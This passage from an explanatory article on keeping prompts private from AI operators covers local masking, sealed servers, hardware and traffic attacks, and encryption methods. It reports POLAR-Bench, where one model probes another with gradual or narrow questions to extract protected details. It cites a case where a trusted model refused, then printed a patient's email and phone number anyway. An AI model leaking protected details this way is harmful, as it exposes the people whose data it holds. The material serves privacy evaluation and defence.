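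Masking too much also causes lasting errors. In one published PAAC example, the user asks how many bird species appear together in a video, and the local model lists "bird", "species" and "highest" as private numbers. Because the software never removes an entry from the list, it would hide these words from the hosted model in every later message.

### When a placeholder isn't enough

Some tasks depend on the real value behind a placeholder. PAAC could find Maria a bus if the agent had a route-planning tool, because the device would give the tool her real address. Without one, the hosted model would have to answer from its training, and it can't recommend a bus from ADDRESS1 to HOSPITAL1. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give travel planning as an example.

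In such cases, PrivScope sends a vaguer version of the value, or the exact value if nothing vaguer works. A combined system could use placeholders for values that only a tool needs and vaguer descriptions for values that the hosted model has to reason about. The local model would have to tell the two kinds of value apart at every step.

Both designs also take time. PAAC's local model ran for 47 seconds on a typical airline task, using a recent Apple computer. More than half of that time went to masking the first message, which contained the customer's record.

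### When the other side asks for more

In both designs, the local model can read everything and decides what leaves the device. Both studies assume that the hosted model does its job and looks at what it receives but doesn't try to get more. An agent may deal with a party that does, such as a recruiter's AI agent that asks Maria's agent why she left her last job.

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models withhold protected information in conversations with other models. A trusted model receives a document, a task and a privacy policy, then talks to another model that tries to obtain both the details the task needs and those the policy protects. The benchmark has 7,852 artificial cases in ten areas, including medicine, finance and recruitment. Software searches the conversation for each detail, so the score doesn't depend on a model judge.

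| Trusted model | Protected details withheld | Needed details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 53.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 81.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.8% | 77.7% |

The strongest models withheld almost everything they should have, but most of them are too large to run on an ordinary computer. The weakest small models, which people could easily run at home, gave away more than half of what they should have withheld. But the small Gemma 4 E4B did far better than Apertus 70B, so someone choosing a local model for this role should look at results like these as well as size. A model can also score well on privacy by being unhelpful, as GPT-OSS 20B did when it held back almost half of what the task needed.

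Models resisted direct requests for everything at once better than a series of narrow yes-or-no questions or a conversation that approached the subject gradually, so a test that used only single messages would make a model look safer than it is. In one published conversation, the trusted model refused to share a patient's contact details, then suggested contacting the patient and printed the email address and phone number. Recruitment had the worst average of the ten areas, with 73.3% of protected details withheld.

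Extra safeguards can help a weak model. When Zheng, Gao and colleagues added PrivacyChecker, which checks whether each disclosure is appropriate, Ministral 3 3B withheld 76% of the protected details instead of 48% and shared nearly as many of the needed ones. PAAC protects details differently, by having software replace the values on a list. A question from the hosted model can't make the device reveal a listed value, whatever the local model writes. But the local model still decides what goes on the list, and the one PAAC used was about the same size as the weakest models in the table.

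The other party in POLAR-Bench was almost always the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and all the cases are in English. The scoring software looks for the details themselves and can miss a paraphrase. A model that wrote "she has been having chemotherapy" instead of "cancer treatment" might pass, so the true leakage could be higher than the scores.

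## Encrypted prompts and sealed servers

A local model that decides what leaves the device will sometimes send too much or hold back a fact the answer needs. Another approach is to send the whole prompt but stop the operator from reading it. TLS can't do this because it protects text only on its way to the server. Apple, Google and Meta have therefore built sealed servers, which decrypt prompts only inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that the companies' own staff can't look into.

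### How Apple's servers handle a prompt

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones and computers, runs small models on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the steps:

1. The device asks for servers, and a machine that shares out the work offers a small group that are likely to be free.
2. The device checks that each server has a certificate showing that it passed Apple's hardware inspections. It also checks the server's *measurements*, short codes computed from the software it is running, against a public log of approved software. Any change to the software changes the codes.
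3. The device encrypts the prompt so that only servers that passed both checks can decrypt it.
4. The encrypted prompt goes through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid but not who sent it.
5. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Engineers call the software check in step 2 *remote attestation*. If Apple installed a version that copied prompts, devices wouldn't send it anything unless Apple also listed that version in the log. Researchers could then examine that version, and Apple couldn't remove the entry without anyone noticing.

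Apple requires that nothing from a request stay on the server once the user has the answer. The servers have no general-purpose log and no tool for logging in remotely, so an engineer fixing a fault can't browse prompts. Only measurements and error reports that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. The server also picks new encryption keys for its storage at every restart, which makes anything left there unreadable. Notion had no such way to check Fireworks AI's promise not to retain Notion's data.

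Longer conversations need a looser rule. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, has captured a newer contents list for Apple's security guide. The list includes an agent for multi-turn conversations with "bounded cross-request state", so the server apparently keeps some information between messages.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple publishes the software images of every version it puts into service, and researchers can compare them with the log. It also supplies a research kit that, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), lets researchers run a copy of the server software on a Mac, modify it and look for flaws.

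One of them found a serious flaw this way. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the security company's researcher could write files to a server as it started up and redirect some of its operating data to a machine he controlled. He demonstrated the attack on a research copy, not on Apple's live servers, and Apple awarded him $150,000. The case is evidence that outside inspection works, but also that Apple's own checks missed a flaw in a system it designed around privacy.

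Outsiders can inspect Apple's software only to a limited extent. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after listing it in the log, so new software may handle prompts before outsiders can study it. Apple has published only part of the source code, the readable form that programmers write. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a commentary from about December 2025, points out that outsiders can't confirm that this code produces the software on the servers. They would need *reproducible builds*, which let anyone turn the source code into an identical copy of the running software.

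Users also have to trust the chips that Apple designs and the companies that run the relay, Fastly and Cloudflare. If those companies colluded with Apple, they could link a request to a person. Apple also writes the software on the user's device, including the part that checks the servers.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to computers it doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes new servers in Google's data centres. The servers use Nvidia's graphics processors and Intel's protected processors, and they run models that Apple developed with Google's Gemini technology. Apple still controls the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. Apple planned to phase in the protections over the summer, so the new servers would not have all of them at first.

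### Google, Meta and the assistants without sealed servers

| System | What it covers | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | Published software, research tools and payments for finding flaws |
| Google's Private AI Compute | At its launch in November 2025, features on Pixel phones such as Magic Cue's suggestions and Recorder's summaries | An outside audit, but no published source code as of late 2025 |
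| Meta's Private Processing | Meta AI's processing of WhatsApp messages | Two detailed audits |

Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a closed-off space for sensitive information that people might expect to stay on their device. Like Apple's system, Google's verifies the server remotely and hides the sender's internet address, according to Digital Watch's *Google launches Private AI Compute for secure cloud-AI*. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini* lists phone features, not the Gemini chatbot, as early uses.

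The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's system, found weaknesses before outsiders did. A malicious server could have given each user a different encryption key, which would have revealed who sent a request. The firm also rated the lack of reproducible builds a severe problem, because a change to a single instruction could hide a back door. The commentary credits Meta with openness for publishing such findings, and judges Apple's system to be the furthest along.

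The operators of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity keep copies of ordinary chats, which suggests that these chats run on conventional servers. OpenAI has said its long-term plans include encrypting messages on the user's device so that even the company couldn't read them. The commentary gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch sealed servers by mid-2027.

Providers have a reason to want sealed servers, since the same hardware can protect a valuable model from thieves. They would also have no readable chats to hand over in a lawsuit like the one *The New York Times* brought. But they could no longer train on the chats, and detecting abuse would be harder. The commentary argues that an exception for serious cases, like the one in OpenAI's plans, probably would not stay narrow, because a provider that can see messages matching some criteria can widen the criteria.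 It calls for providers to publish how often they use the exception, in a form outsiders can verify.

### Attacks on the hardware

The privacy of a sealed server depends on its chips, and researchers have repeatedly defeated the protections in the chips that most of the industry uses. In October 2025 a team disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads protected memory on recent Intel and AMD servers through a device placed between the processor and the memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

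Neither chipmaker treated this as a fault to repair. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) replied that the research didn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that a newer attack, DDRop, goes beyond reading data by using a circuit board costing under $200 to block updates to a server's memory. The processor then keeps using old data. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief access to the machine. On Intel's system, the researchers could alter the measurement a protected machine presents, so that a machine they controlled would pass the check as trusted.

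The chipmakers' position makes sense for a bank that rents a server and worries mainly about hackers, because the bank can rely on the data centre's guards, but it makes less sense for someone who wants to keep a prompt from the operator, who employs those guards. Apple does plan for physical attackers. It photographs the components of its own servers before sealing them and fits a tamper-detecting switch. It also prevents anyone from steering a person's requests to a chosen server, so an attacker who opened one machine would see only a small, random share of prompts. For its servers at Google, Apple keeps a permanent record of the hardware. Where a compromised component could expose user data, it requires proof from at least two chips by independent makers.

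The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two other attacks on AMD's protection, which need no circuit board. They work when the attacker controls the server's basic software, as an operator does. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts and could fake the signed report of what software a machine is running. This time AMD has issued corrections for the processors, and it planned to send server makers the remaining updates in November and December 2026. Google's system uses AMD-based protection, according to InfoQ (2025), but the researchers tested Mior on one laboratory machine, not on any company's assistant.

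A device can verify a genuine server and still end up encrypting its data to a compromised one, according to work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026). The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the server check to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

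These attacks all require far more than a stolen password. The intruders Dragos detected at three ordinary providers could copy readable requests, but an intruder at a sealed server would also have to defeat the chip or the attestation.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone without access to the server may still learn what a conversation is about. Assistants usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise topics from these patterns. The attack worked on 28 popular language models, often with near-perfect scores.

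Rare topics are harder to detect reliably, because even a few false alarms per thousand chats would outnumber the real cases. McDonald and Bar Or tested the software with up to 10,000 unrelated chats for every chat on the target topic. For many models, it identified 5% to 20% of the chats on a sensitive subject such as money laundering, with no false alarms. If a network carried a million chats and 100 of them were about money laundering, an observer with those rates would find five to 20 of them and wrongly flag no others. That might be enough for a government looking for people who discuss a banned subject.

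McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences: adding random padding, sending several words together and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Padding and extra packets use more data, and grouping words makes the answer appear less smoothly. Their study covered ordinary encrypted connections, but a sealed server that sends its answers in the same way would produce similar traffic patterns. A relay doesn't prevent this, because an observer on the user's network sees the traffic before it reaches the relay.

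### Maria's request on a sealed server

Suppose Maria asks Apple Intelligence to write her cover letter and her phone passes the request to Private Cloud Compute. The phone sends all 45 words, including the cancer treatment and Tom's number.

| Who | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| The café's wireless network | That her phone contacted the relay, and the size and timing of the traffic |
| The relay company | Her internet address, but not the request |
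| Apple's machines that share out the work | Which model the request needs, but not who sent it |
| The software on the chosen server | Everything, until it returns the letter |
| Apple's staff | Nothing, if the protections hold |

The model works from the full text, so Maria avoids the loss of quality that PAPILLON's rewriting can cause. PAPILLON's measure would put leakage at 100%, because all six private units reach a hosted model. This score is based on the assumption that an operator can read anything its model receives, which doesn't hold for a sealed server. Maria would still have to check what the recruiter could learn from the letter.

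### Disguising names and numbers

Encryption on the user's own device doesn't depend on the operator's chips, but a model can do little with a prompt it can't read. *Prεεmpt* (2025) describes Preempt, a system that uses two methods to change only the sensitive parts of a prompt.

For identifiers, it uses *format-preserving encryption*, which turns a value into another of the same form. A 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number, and a date becomes another valid date. The encryption shuffles all values of that form, and a secret key determines the shuffle. Each value has its own substitute, so the device can use the key to recover the original exactly. Without the key, the substitute should reveal nothing but the form. Unlike Rescriber, which needs a stored list to restore its placeholders, this method needs only the key.

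A given key always replaces a name with the same substitute. This helps the model tell people apart, but it also lets the operator notice that two chats mention the same person. A device could prevent that by using a new key for each chat.

Encryption doesn't suit numbers whose size matters. It could turn an age of 41 into 87, and the advice would then be for someone of 87. Preempt therefore adds random noise to such numbers, with a guarantee called *metric differential privacy*. For any two possible true values, x and x′, and any number y that the device might send, the rule is:

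> probability of sending y if the truth is x ≤ e^(ε × distance between x and x′) × probability of sending y if the truth is x′

The device adds more noise when the setting ε (epsilon) is smaller. If ε is 0.5 for each year of age, any number the device sends is at most 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely for a 41-year-old as for a 42-year-old. Between 41 and 61 the limit is about 22,000 times (e^10), so the guarantee hides the exact age but not the approximate age, and the operator may easily rule out 61 for a 41-year-old.

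With this setting, the most common form of such noise shifts an age by two years on average. If the device drew fresh noise for each of 25 prompts, an operator who averaged the results would typically be wrong by only about half a year. Reusing the same noisy value in every prompt prevents this.

After Preempt, with invented substitutes, Maria's request might read:

> Write a cover letter for the ward nurse post at St Anne's Hospital, Leeds. I am Grace Holt, 43, with ten years in intensive care. I left my last post in March for cancer treatment. My referee is my brother-in-law, Adam Pryce, 0278 615 9304.

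The device can restore both names and the phone number exactly, but the noise is harder to undo. The letter would list ten years' experience for Maria instead of nine, so she would have to correct it herself or tell the system not to change that number.

The operator would still see the post, the hospital, the city, the illness, the month she left and the family tie. By the earlier rough estimate, those facts probably fit only one nurse in Leeds. Preempt's guarantees cover only the values it changes, so they don't ensure Maria's anonymity or protect details its detector misses. Encrypting a name takes very little computing, so the main drawbacks are the work of finding the sensitive details and the slightly wrong numbers.

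### Computing on text that stays encrypted

*On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), a survey, describes *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server run a model on a prompt without decrypting it. In a simple version, combining the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 produces the encrypted form of 5, which only the user can decrypt. This could protect every word of a prompt, and the guarantee would depend on the mathematics of the encryption instead of on a chip.

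This kind of encryption is hard to use efficiently with language models. It handles addition and multiplication, but the models also use other operations. One system in the survey replaced one of the model's functions with a simpler one and approximated others. Other designs use the encryption only for the multiplications and split the remaining work between parties who exchange messages. *Privacy in Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, judged applying cryptography directly to language models highly inefficient because of the extra computing and communication.

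Search is a more manageable use because it mostly consists of multiplying and adding. Suppose a server holds four records and the user wants the third. The device sends encrypted forms of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each record by its number and adds up the results:

> 0 × record 1 + 0 × record 2 + 1 × record 3 + 0 × record 4 = record 3

The whole calculation takes place under encryption, so the server's operator can't tell that it returned record 3. Cryptographers call this *private information retrieval*. The server must process every record for each search, because skipping one would reveal that the user didn't want it. Apple's security guide lists the technique as a way for its sealed servers to look up information on ordinary servers.

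Searching by meaning works similarly. Software represents the query and each record as a list of numbers. Multiplying the corresponding numbers in two lists and adding the products gives a score for how well the query and record match. If the stored records are encrypted too, the operator can read neither the query nor the records. The device decrypts the scores and picks the best matches.

An agent could use such a search to find the hospital's email in Maria's online archive. The guarantee covers the query and, in that version, the archive, but it ends when the device decrypts the email. A hosted model would need the email's text to write the reply, so keeping the email private at that step requires a local model or a sealed server.

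### Splitting the model

*PFID* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a language model between the user's device and a server. The model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one table of numbers into another. Some layers run on the device and others on the server, and the two exchange these tables, known as *hidden states*, instead of words. The device compresses each table with *singular value decomposition*, which separates it into parts that can be ranked by importance. The device withholds some of the information from the server and uses it to restore what the server returns.

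PFID tests its method on machine translation and aims for overall performance comparable to an ordinary hosted model. It describes its goal as camouflaging the user's input, a weaker claim than encryption. Hidden states carry the meaning of the text because the later layers need it, so an operator with its own copy of the early layers could try many possible texts and see whose hidden states match most closely. The held-back information makes this harder, but unlike Preempt's ε, it doesn't set a known limit on what the operator can learn.

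The design also requires the provider to give users part of its model. That is easy with open models but unattractive to companies that keep their models secret. In return, the user's device takes over some of the computing.

| Design | Part of the prompt it covers | Type of guarantee | What Maria's request would still reveal to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt's encryption | Identifiers it detects | Mathematical, while the key stays secret | The illness, the family tie, the hospital and the city |
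| Preempt's noise | Numbers it detects | Mathematical limit, set by ε | Her approximate age and experience |
| Homomorphic encryption of the whole prompt | All of it | Mathematical, while the key stays secret | When she sent it and roughly how long it was |
| Encrypted search | The query, and the records if they are encrypted too | Mathematical, for the search only | Whatever she then sends to a hosted model |
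| PFID | All of it, in altered form | No stated limit | Possibly much of the text |

Maria could also combine approaches. If her phone replaced both names and the phone number before sending the request to a sealed server, an attacker who broke the server's protection would find a letter for Grace Holt. The attacker would still see the illness and the hospital, but not Tom's name or number.
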